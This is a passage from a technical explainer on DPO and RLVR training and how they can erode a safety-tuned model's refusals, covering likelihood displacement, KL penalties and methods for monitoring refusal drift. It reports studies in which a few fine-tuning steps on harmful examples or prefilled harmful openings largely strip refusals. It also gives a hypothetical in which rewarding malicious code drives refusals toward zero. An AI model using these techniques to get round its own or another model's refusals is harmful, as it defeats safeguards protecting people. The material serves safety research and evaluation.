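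Policy B has the lower loss, although its refusal is ten times less likely than at the start, because the harmful answer is a hundred times less likely and the loss depends only on the relative change between the two. Their combined probability has fallen by almost 0.028, which must have gone to other responses. The loss is the same whether those are better refusals or more harmful instructions.

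The gradient has the same blind spot. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $w = 1 - \sigma(\beta \cdot \text{margin})$. The weight $w$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.47 for policy A. Training moves the model's weights in a direction that would raise the refusal and lower the harmful answer, each with strength 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047. But both responses depend on the same weights. If the push against the harmful answer also lowers the refusal, the refusal can lose probability overall.

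### The two anchors

DPO measures the policy's preference only relative to the reference's. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) splits the margin into the policy's preference between the two responses minus the reference's. If the reference gives the refusal a probability of 0.01 and the harmful answer 0.04, a policy that gives them 0.02 and 0.03 has a lower loss than the reference but still favours the harmful answer. This is common in practice. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that a DPO model gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs it ranked correctly by its margin.

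DPO also ties the model to its dataset. In the original recipe, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference model and have people choose between them, though developers often reuse a public dataset instead. Training directly raises or lowers the probabilities of only the responses in the dataset. The probabilities of other responses change indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and the same weights produce every response.

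The reverse KL penalty in the original objective covers all responses, but minimizing the DPO loss can't guarantee that protection. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* by deriving the same loss from a much weaker objective, which penalizes divergence only on the responses in the dataset and leaves the policy free everywhere else.

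They also considered prompts for which a response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, which is likely when the dataset holds two responses out of billions. They showed that, for such a prompt, every optimal policy under the weaker objective gives each response in the dataset, including preferred ones, at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. This result describes optimal solutions, and a real training run may stop well short of one.

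DPO's exact link to RLHF also assumes that the policy can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that a real network's policy can represent only some reward functions, so DPO may learn a distorted one.

### Coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) concludes that DPO needs data with global coverage to reach the best policy. This means there is a constant $C$ such that no policy gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. In effect, the reference must give every possible response a reasonable chance. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

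A simplified version of Song and colleagues' counterexample has three responses. The reference gives the first two a probability of almost 0.5 each and the third a probability of one in a million. People like the first two equally, and the dataset compares only those two. A policy that gives them 0.01 each and the third 0.98 has the same DPO loss as the reference, because the first two have lost the same proportion of their probability and the margin between them is still zero. However, the policy's reverse KL from the reference is 13.4 nats. If the reference gave the third response no probability, the divergence would be infinite, which is the case they use in their proof.

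A KL penalty on the policy's own samples would catch this at once, because 98 samples in 100 would be the third response. For such a penalty Song and colleagues prove a bound. If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The reference has a KL penalty of zero, so if a policy scores higher than the reference on reward minus penalty, its penalty can't exceed its gain in reward.

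The same reasoning applies to RLVR but gives less assurance. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a penalty on the whole response, the limit on divergence from the reference is 1/β, which is 25 nats at β = 0.04 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. The 10,000-token solution in the earlier example differed from its reference by 500 nats, well within the second limit. The bound is also an average over the training prompts, so a maths-only run does not bound divergence on harmful requests at any β.

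Song and colleagues also measured the difference. They trained small open models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts, using either plain DPO or HyPO, which adds a reverse KL penalty to DPO. HyPO computes the penalty on responses that the policy writes during training, and these responses don't need labels.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
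| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model had moved more than a nat per token from its reference. That is a lot of drift for a method derived from an objective with a KL penalty. Here the explicit penalty both reduced drift and improved the summaries, unlike in most of the maths experiments.

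In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue that the KL term is too weak to prevent overfitting to a fixed dataset. Their χPO changes one line of DPO to add a chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Pipano and colleagues later compared χPO with DPO on summarization, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO won 51.8% of comparisons against the starting model after one pass through the data, but only 34.7% after four. χPO's win rate fell much less, from 51.2% to 48.3%.

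### When training on refusals reduces refusals

In real DPO training, as with Policy B in the worked example, the preferred response can lose probability while the loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning.

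They produced the catastrophic kind in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token, and they trained on a single prompt with a single preference pair. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained.

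They explain this geometrically. A model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well its vector matches the vector for the current context. Training on a pair moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for how common a word is. If the preferred token is "No" at (−3, 1) and the rejected token is "Never" at (−4, 0), the difference is (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "Never" is more negative. "Yes" at (3, 1) then gets a push of 3 + 1 = 4, while "Nope" at (−3, 0) gets −3. The subtraction removes what the preferred and rejected responses have in common, so training can favour a response nobody intended.

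Pairs of refusals are similar in just this way. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests, and set out to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, they sampled two responses from the model itself. A judge model labelled each one, refusals beat non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rates on the training prompts were much lower:

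| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop. The loss included the reference model throughout training, but the trained model still refused less often than the reference.

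Changing the data worked best. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were, then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which raised refusals. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a range of models caused no displacement.

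The two models were small and trained on a narrow dataset, so the size of the drop may differ with a large lab's preference mix. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, where displacement is probably often harmless. For refusals, though, the result contradicts the common assumption that including a reference in the loss is enough to preserve the reference's behavior.

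### Is displacement always bad?

Song and colleagues offer a more favourable reading. Sometimes the best response isn't in the dataset, and both responses in a pair should lose probability to it. In their example, three responses lie on a line, each with probability 1/3 under the reference. The data compare only the first two, and people prefer the second. A simple model learns that responses further along the line are better, and might end with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred response has lost probability and the third has gained it, which is what training should do if the third really is the best.

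This is also how "Yes" becomes more likely when a model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The model extrapolates from the difference between the two responses, and whether that helps depends on which responses lie further in that direction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a related effect, in which training on one pair also changed responses with similar meanings in other pairs. It suggests this interference as a possible cause of displacement.

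*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) traces a second weakness of DPO to the weight $w$. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so DPO pushes less and less on the refusal even if the refusal is still unlikely. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches 22 nats, which is only 0.22 nats per token over a 100-token response. The paper's alternative trains directly on refusals at constant strength, including refusals that begin after a few tokens of a harmful answer, and separately lowers the probability of harmful answers. It substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

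*More is Less* (2025) compared DPO safety data from one model with data from several, and found that models trained on their own responses resisted jailbreaks much better. Razin and colleagues succeeded with mixed-source data, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies used different tests and saw different failures. *More is Less* attributes the weaker resistance to superficial cues that made preferred and rejected responses too easy to tell apart. The responses in a good pair probably differ in whether they refuse and in little else.

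Pipano and colleagues tried to fix the loss itself with SquaredPO, which in effect raises β for a response as its probability falls. With DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data went on losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model stayed near 51% through all four passes, so it avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved the model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, from September 2026, still calls displacement a critical issue for this family of methods and proposes using ambiguous pairs only as hints about a direction.

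### Dropping or loosening the reference

Preference training may not need the reference, given how little it guarantees. SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, replaces each log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed amount. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, it raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. It also cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%.

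The SimPO models stayed fairly close to their starting point without any KL term. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and large models' general resistance to forgetting. But they measured divergence on preferred responses from held-out data, so they would have missed any shift in probability toward responses outside that data. They also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates, though they saw no sign of this with well-chosen settings.

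Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the reference but let β vary from pair to pair. Their method, ε-DPO, blends the outputs of the policy and the reference to estimate how the policy would rank a pair if β were slightly higher or lower. It then raises or lowers β for that pair if doing so would separate the two responses more clearly. ε-DPO scored 46.4% in the same AlpacaEval 2 test, above both DPO and SimPO. A uniform β was a weak baseline here, as in the work on selective penalties in maths training. Lee and colleagues caution that they didn't design the method for safety.

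### DPO and RLVR compared

In reinforcement learning, if probability moves to a bad response on a training prompt, the policy will soon sample that response, and the reward or the KL penalty can then lower its probability. DPO lacks this protection because it never samples from the policy. Its advantage is that the prompts in a preference dataset can include harmful requests.

| | DPO | RLVR with KL penalty | RLVR without KL penalty |
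|---|---|---|---|
| What training samples | Nothing new; it reuses fixed pairs of responses | The policy's own responses | The policy's own responses |
| What the loss anchors | The difference between two log-ratios in each pair | The policy's divergence from the reference on those samples | Nothing; clipping limits only the change within a batch |
| On which prompts | Those in the preference data, which may include harmful requests | Those in the training batch, often only maths and code | None |
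| What happens to a new bad response on a training prompt | The loss doesn't register it | The penalty opposes it if the reference found it unlikely | Training opposes it only if the final answer is wrong |
| Effect of β = 0 | The model learns nothing | The penalty disappears and the reward remains | Already the case |

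## What limits drift without a penalty, and how to measure it

Setting β to 0 removes the only term in the GRPO loss that refers to the starting model, but in practice the policy doesn't drift without limit. Lambert shows logs from a run that trained OLMo-2-7B, an open base model, using GRPO with β = 0 on about a million sampled responses. The KL divergence from the starting model rose for a while and then fluctuated, while the reward climbed. Lambert calls this pattern healthy.

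Four things besides the penalty limit how far a policy drifts: clipping, a small learning rate, the length of the run, and training on the policy's own samples. Several studies have found that policies trained this way keep most of their earlier skills, even with β = 0. But those studies mostly measured skills rather than refusals, so anyone who starts from a safety-tuned model has to check refusals separately.

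### Limits on each update

The clip's limits compound across updates, so ten updates at the usual upper limit of 1.2 multiply a token's probability by about 6.2, and ten at DAPO's limit of 1.28 multiply it by about 11.8. Ten updates at the lower limit of 0.8 could reduce a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.1. At 1.2 per update, a token with a probability of one in a million could become almost certain in 76 updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the clip gives no useful bound over a whole run.

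The clip also acts only on tokens that the policy sampled during training, which in a maths run include almost no refusals.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), compared two Qwen2.5-Math-7B models trained with DAPO, one with an upper clipping limit of 0.2 and one with 0.28. The 0.2 limit left more token positions almost unchanged, but the positions that changed most changed more than they did with 0.28. The tighter limit seems to have concentrated the drift as well as reducing it.

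Lambert reports that several newer recipes for agents, which use tools over many turns, skip updates on tokens where the policy has moved too far from the copy that generated the response. This stabilizes training, but as with clipping, that copy is updated along with the policy. Many of the newer recipes have also dropped the penalty towards the starting model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and others found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

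The learning rate sets the size of every update, including those that clipping doesn't affect. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested its effect in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. With a forward KL loss, a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting and kept about the same accuracy on the new task. The learning rate mattered more than whether the student wrote its own training text. Distillation isn't RLVR, but the result suggests that a smaller step size could explain some effects credited to the choice of algorithm.

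A longer run allows more drift because the changes from each update can add up. The two main studies of forgetting trained models for only one or two passes through a dataset. Hong and colleagues' image model, trained without a penalty, began to lose earlier abilities only late in training, so good retention after a short run doesn't guarantee good retention after a long one.

### Learning from its own samples

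Even when the objective doesn't favour staying close to the original model, training tends to find a solution near it, because it starts there and learns from text the model itself writes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a version of this for an idealized case.

Suppose a model answers many times and we throw away every wrong answer. The remaining answers keep their relative frequencies. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this filtered one has the smallest reverse KL from the original. In the earlier example, where the model was right with probability 0.12, that reverse KL is 2.12 nats.

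Now suppose the 0.12 consists of an algebraic solution with probability 0.08 and a geometric one with probability 0.04. Filtering gives a policy that uses algebra two-thirds of the time. If we instead used supervised fine-tuning on a textbook that contains only the geometric solution, the target would be a policy that always uses geometry, which is log(1/0.04) = 3.22 nats from the original. Both policies are always right, but the second is further from the original because its target comes from outside data.

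The theorem treats policy-gradient training as repeated rounds of this filtering, with the policy refitted to its own successes after each round. Under certain conditions, the policy converges to the always-correct policy closest to its starting point, among those it can represent. One condition restricts which policies are representable, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet it. The proof also needs each refit to be nearly complete, whereas a real run takes a small gradient step. In the simplest case, small steps favour whichever correct answer was already more common, so the policy ends up somewhat further from its starting point than the theorem predicts.

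Like the KL penalty, the theorem covers only the training prompts.

### Skills kept without the penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with a range of settings, some with GRPO, using β = 0 and a reward only for success, and others with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming.

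As GRPO improved the new skill, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing old skills, most sharply when the new task was maths. A comparison of four training methods on the chemistry task suggested that the source of the data caused the difference. The two methods that learned from the policy's own samples caused little forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which both use fixed responses, caused more. Learning from wrong answers can't explain the difference, because GRPO and SimPO both do it.

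Shenfeld and colleagues also used a toy problem to look for a quantity that would predict forgetting. They took a small network that could recognize both digits and clothing, trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

| Measured change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
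| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight changes, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Supervised training on labels chosen to solve the digit task with the least divergence from the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that staying close to the original model matters more than the choice of algorithm.

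The 0.96 quoted in Lambert's lecture comes from the toy problem, and the figure for the language models was 0.71. None of the language-model runs included a KL penalty, so they show that a model can keep its skills when trained at β = 0, but not whether a penalty would have preserved more of them.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Retaining by Doing*. In each run, they trained one of four Llama and Qwen instruct models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), then measured the gain on that task and the average loss on the others. The table gives results for the two larger models, in percentage points, with β = 0.05 for GRPO. A negative loss means the other scores improved.

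| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

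When Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0), gains and losses were about the same, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Clipping never applied either, because their runs updated the policy immediately after sampling. The remaining explanations for the small losses are training on the policy's own samples, the learning rate and the short runs.

Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because fine-tuning often erodes safety. But they report the safety scores only as part of an average with MATH and the two tasks not used in training. A 10-point fall on one test lowers this five-test average by only 2 points, and small gains on the other four could cancel it. The results are encouraging for someone who starts with an instruct model, but an average loss of 0.2 points can't establish that the model still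 refuses harmful requests as reliably as before.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

Chen and colleagues explain their results with a simulation in which a policy has an old behaviour and a new one, each represented by a bell curve. Reverse KL training moved the new curve towards its target and left the old one largely unchanged. When they increased the distance to the target, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting. A policy with only one curve lost more of its overlap with the old behaviour under reverse KL (0.70) than under forward KL (0.64).

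Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan formalise this picture by separating two kinds of forgetting. In the first, the old behaviour loses all its probability. In the second, it keeps its probability but changes in character. They prove that supervised training on new data alone causes the first kind. Reverse KL training towards a target that includes the old behaviour avoids the first kind, and the second shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviours become more distinct.

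Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's retention theorem requires the target to include the old behaviour. They also analyse a reward-seeking objective with a separate KL anchor to a reference. With the anchor set to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever behaviour earns more reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to a run with β = 0. When the behaviours overlap, even a positive anchor fails to preserve the old behaviour unless it exceeds a threshold. Their model also has no prompts, only two behaviours that compete for the same probability, so it doesn't describe refusals on prompts outside the training set.

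They also identify a more practical problem, which they call starvation. If the old behaviour makes up 1% of the policy's samples, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none of it, and the update then doesn't account for it. Drawing 5% of each batch from old samples reduces that chance to about 2%. A maths-only run is an extreme case, because no batch contains a harmful request.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning naturally preserves old behaviour. The researchers trained image-reading models on five tasks in succession: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the starting models did poorly, arguing that models in earlier studies might already have seen the benchmarks in pretraining. Standard reinforcement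 learning substantially reduced performance on the earlier tasks. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn.

Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to where GRPO measures the divergence. It uses prompts from the current task, while forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. Their bound on forgetting uses the old prompts and the old policy's responses. Where $K$ is the forward KL over a whole response, averaged over old prompts, and $B$ is the range of the reward, the average reward on the old task can change by at most

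$$B\sqrt{K/2}$$

For refusals, if the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, then $B = 1$. The bound guarantees that the rate of harmful answers rises by no more than 5 percentage points only if $K$ is at most 0.005 nats over the whole response. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing. A real policy can easily move 2 nats by rewording its refusals, so a developer also has to look at the responses.

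Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because a language model has too many old tasks to test. This problem mostly doesn't apply to refusals, because developers know which behaviour they want to keep and public sets of harmful requests already exist. They can test directly whether the model still refuses such requests, instead of inferring this from KL on maths problems.

### One drift figure is not enough

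In Chen and colleagues' runs, the correlation between forgetting and forward KL on the new task was only 0.52. Among their smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on Countdown with GRPO, had a KL of 70.6 and no average loss on other tasks. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on MMLU with its own filtered answers, had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. The two KL figures aren't on a common scale because the tasks differ, but a fixed alarm threshold between them would have flagged the Llama run and missed the Qwen run.

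*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports small experiments in which two runs had almost identical drift, 0.01093 and 0.01092, measured by the distance between sets of responses instead of KL. One run retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

An average over all tokens can also hide large changes at the few that matter. The Qwen team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a DAPO version trained without a KL penalty and found that the two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions. For SimpleRL, a more restrained recipe, the figure was over 98%. Yet when the team replaced a small fraction of the DAPO model's token choices with the base model's, its maths performance fell to the base model's level.

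The changes were largest near the start of each response, with a smaller increase near the end, and DAPO sometimes overturned predictions the base model had been confident in. These results come from maths and science questions, but they are still a concern for anyone starting from a safety-tuned model, because a refusal is usually a confident prediction in the first few tokens.

### Three sets of prompts

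To measure drift, the developer should keep a frozen copy of the original safety-tuned model for comparison. If training has several stages, the copy should come from before the first one, even if a later stage uses a newer reference for its penalty. Otherwise each stage may look harmless while the total change goes unnoticed. The developer should also save the system prompt, chat template and sampling settings, since changing any of them can alter refusals even when the weights stay the same.

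The next step is to fix three sets of prompts that are kept out of training: problems from the training task, ordinary chat, and harmful requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a method that adds safety training to reasoning models, with separate KL curves for safety prompts and general ones. Adding a third curve for the training task shows how much drift the reward is causing, and the chat curve shows whether that drift is spreading beyond the task.

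For each set, the developer records the divergence at every token position $k$:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_k} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of prompts and responses with at least $k$ tokens, and $y_{<k}$ is the response before token $k$. The KL compares the two models' full next-token distributions on the same text, which gives an exact value at each position, without the sampling noise of the $k_1$ and $k_3$ estimators.

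The KL should be measured on both the original model's responses and fresh responses from the policy. The forward KL in the formula, measured on the original model's responses, becomes large when the policy stops favouring the original refusals. These responses need to be generated only once, so the curves from different checkpoints are directly comparable. The reverse KL, measured on the policy's fresh responses, shows where the policy now writes things that the original model would not. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used this second version to track fine-tuned models on harmful requests.

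If storage or software limits leave only each model's most likely tokens available, KL may be undefined because a token on one list is missing from the other. The Qwen team instead used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats).

The curves should show each token position separately. If the first token of a refusal diverges by 3 nats and the other 299 by 0.01 each, the average is only 0.02 nats per token. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives workable settings for small reasoning models. It samples responses of up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 0.6 and plots the first 512 positions, with a close-up of the first 30. For a reasoning model, it makes sense to count positions both from the start of the chain of thought and from the start of the final answer.

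A high KL on harmful requests doesn't always mean safety has got worse. In *SAVeR$^2$*, a high KL was a goal of the training, which aimed to change the model's reasoning about such requests throughout the response. A rise in KL shows that something has changed, but the responses need to be read to tell whether safety has got worse.

### The first words of a refusal

Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the response. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They also compared each chat model's predictions with its base version's on the same harmful answers, and the predictions differed much more in the first few tokens than later on.

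The openings had a large effect even on base models. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no opening supplied, 16.4% when Qi and colleagues started its response with "I cannot", and 2.1% when they started it with "I apologize, but I cannot". To explain this pattern, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes that once a response has begun as a refusal, the rest is easy to predict, so safety training has little left to teach the model about later tokens.

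A few gradient steps can remove refusals of this kind. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first tokens. This was a deliberate attack using supervised training, and maths RLVR puts no such direct pressure on refusals.

So the probability of a refusal opening makes a good early warning. The developer lists the openings that the original model uses on the harmful requests and computes the probability that the policy gives to each. If "I" has probability 0.98 and "cannot" follows it with probability 0.90, the opening has probability 0.88. Suppose the second figure falls to 0.60 during training. The opening is then at 0.59, and the warning comes before anyone has sampled a single harmful answer. Adding up the probabilities of all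 the openings on the list avoids a false alarm when the policy merely switches from one to another. (If one opening is the beginning of another, only the shorter one should count.)

A reasoning model's response begins with a chain of thought, so the developer should sample several chains for each request, compute the probability of a refusal at the start of the final answer after each one, and average the results. This average can still be too low if the policy refuses in words that aren't on the list, or too high if it begins with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway.

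A second test, which also takes little compute, starts the response with a few words of a harmful answer and lets the policy continue. In the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of words grew. Many safety-tuned models will do badly on this test before any further training, so the useful measure is the change from the original model's rate.

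### Scoring whole responses

At every saved checkpoint, the policy should generate a full response to each harmful request, and a judge model or a person should decide whether the response is harmful. KL curves and response openings can't replace this judgment. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. The judge and its instructions need to stay the same for the whole run, and people should check a sample of its decisions, especially if the policy's style has changed. For a reasoning model, it is worth scoring the chain of thought separately from the answer, because it may contain harmful instructions that the answer leaves out.

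The same checkpoints also need a test of over-refusal, because a policy that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests. This test uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Reporting scores on the training task alongside both results lets the developer weigh an earlier checkpoint's better refusal of harmful requests against its lower maths score.

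### How many prompts are needed

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 10% of difficult requests, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 15%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm, allowing for a change in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. If each model answers a separate random sample of requests, the number needed for each is

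$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.10$, $p_2 = 0.15$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.125. The two terms in the numerator are 0.917 and 0.392, so $n = 1.309^2/0.0025$, or about 686 requests per model. With the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, the chance of detecting the rise is only 49%. A result of "no significant change" on a test of that size is weak evidence that refusals survived.

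Giving both models the same requests usually helps, because the comparison then depends only on the requests where their results differ. Suppose 7% of requests go from a safe answer to a harmful one and 2% go the other way. The net rise is still 5 points, but a paired test (McNemar's test) needs only about 280 requests. If the figures are 10% and 5%, it needs about 470. The developer can't know these figures in advance, so planning for the larger number is safer.

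Sampling ten responses to each of 330 requests gives a better estimate for those requests, which is useful when a model refuses the same request only some of the time. But it doesn't cover new kinds of request, as 3,300 different requests could.

Smaller rates require many more requests. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per model in the unpaired design. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 checkpoints and a 5% risk at each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the tests were independent. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, but raises the requirement in the 10% to 15% example from 686 requests to about 1,300. A developer can use fewer requests by screening every checkpoint with a few hundred, then running a larger test with fresh requests on any checkpoint that looks worse and on the one intended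 for release.

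## What experiments show about refusals after reasoning training

Experiments on open models suggest that RLVR slightly weakens a safety-tuned model's refusals, while supervised fine-tuning on long written reasoning can weaken them badly. In the clearest comparison, all runs started from the same Qwen2.5 instruct model. The share of harmful answers rose by 4 percentage points after RLVR and by 15 and 34 points after two versions of supervised fine-tuning.

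It is still unknown how much of the smaller rise depends on the KL penalty, because none of the main studies both varies β during reasoning training and reports refusals separately from other scores. The studies show that the choice of training data and prompts can matter a great deal.

### A theorem about safety drift

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that RLVR preserves safety, and support it with a theorem and a set of measurements. The theorem relies on the KL penalty, but the runs they trained themselves had almost no KL penalty.

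The theorem divides the possible responses to a prompt into paths. A path $r$ is a general way of responding, such as refusing or solving a problem by algebra. Each path has a probability $g(r)$ of giving a correct answer and a probability $s(r)$ of giving a safe one. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is again the tilted reference, here with each path weighted by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$. The safety rate then changes by

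$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\star}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof shows that the two are equal. The covariance is negative when the paths that earn the reward tend to be the unsafe ones. If correctness and safety are statistically independent across the reference's paths, the covariance is zero and the best policy is exactly as safe as the reference. Cho and colleagues' theoretical case for RLVR depends on this independence.

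An invented example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the training set includes a request for malicious code, along with tests that the code must pass. The reference refuses 90% of the time and writes working code 10% of the time. Refusing is the safe response, but only the working code passes the tests. At β = 1, the best policy refuses 77% of the time. At β = 0.1, it refuses 0.04% of the time.

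On an ordinary maths problem, nearly every path is safe, so $s$ barely varies and the covariance is close to zero. The theorem holds for these problems, but they don't call for refusals, so there is no refusal behaviour to protect.

### What the theorem leaves out

Cho and colleagues suggest treating the reward as zero for prompts outside the target task, such as harmful requests in a maths run. Every path then has $w = 1$, so the covariance is zero and the theorem predicts no change in refusals.

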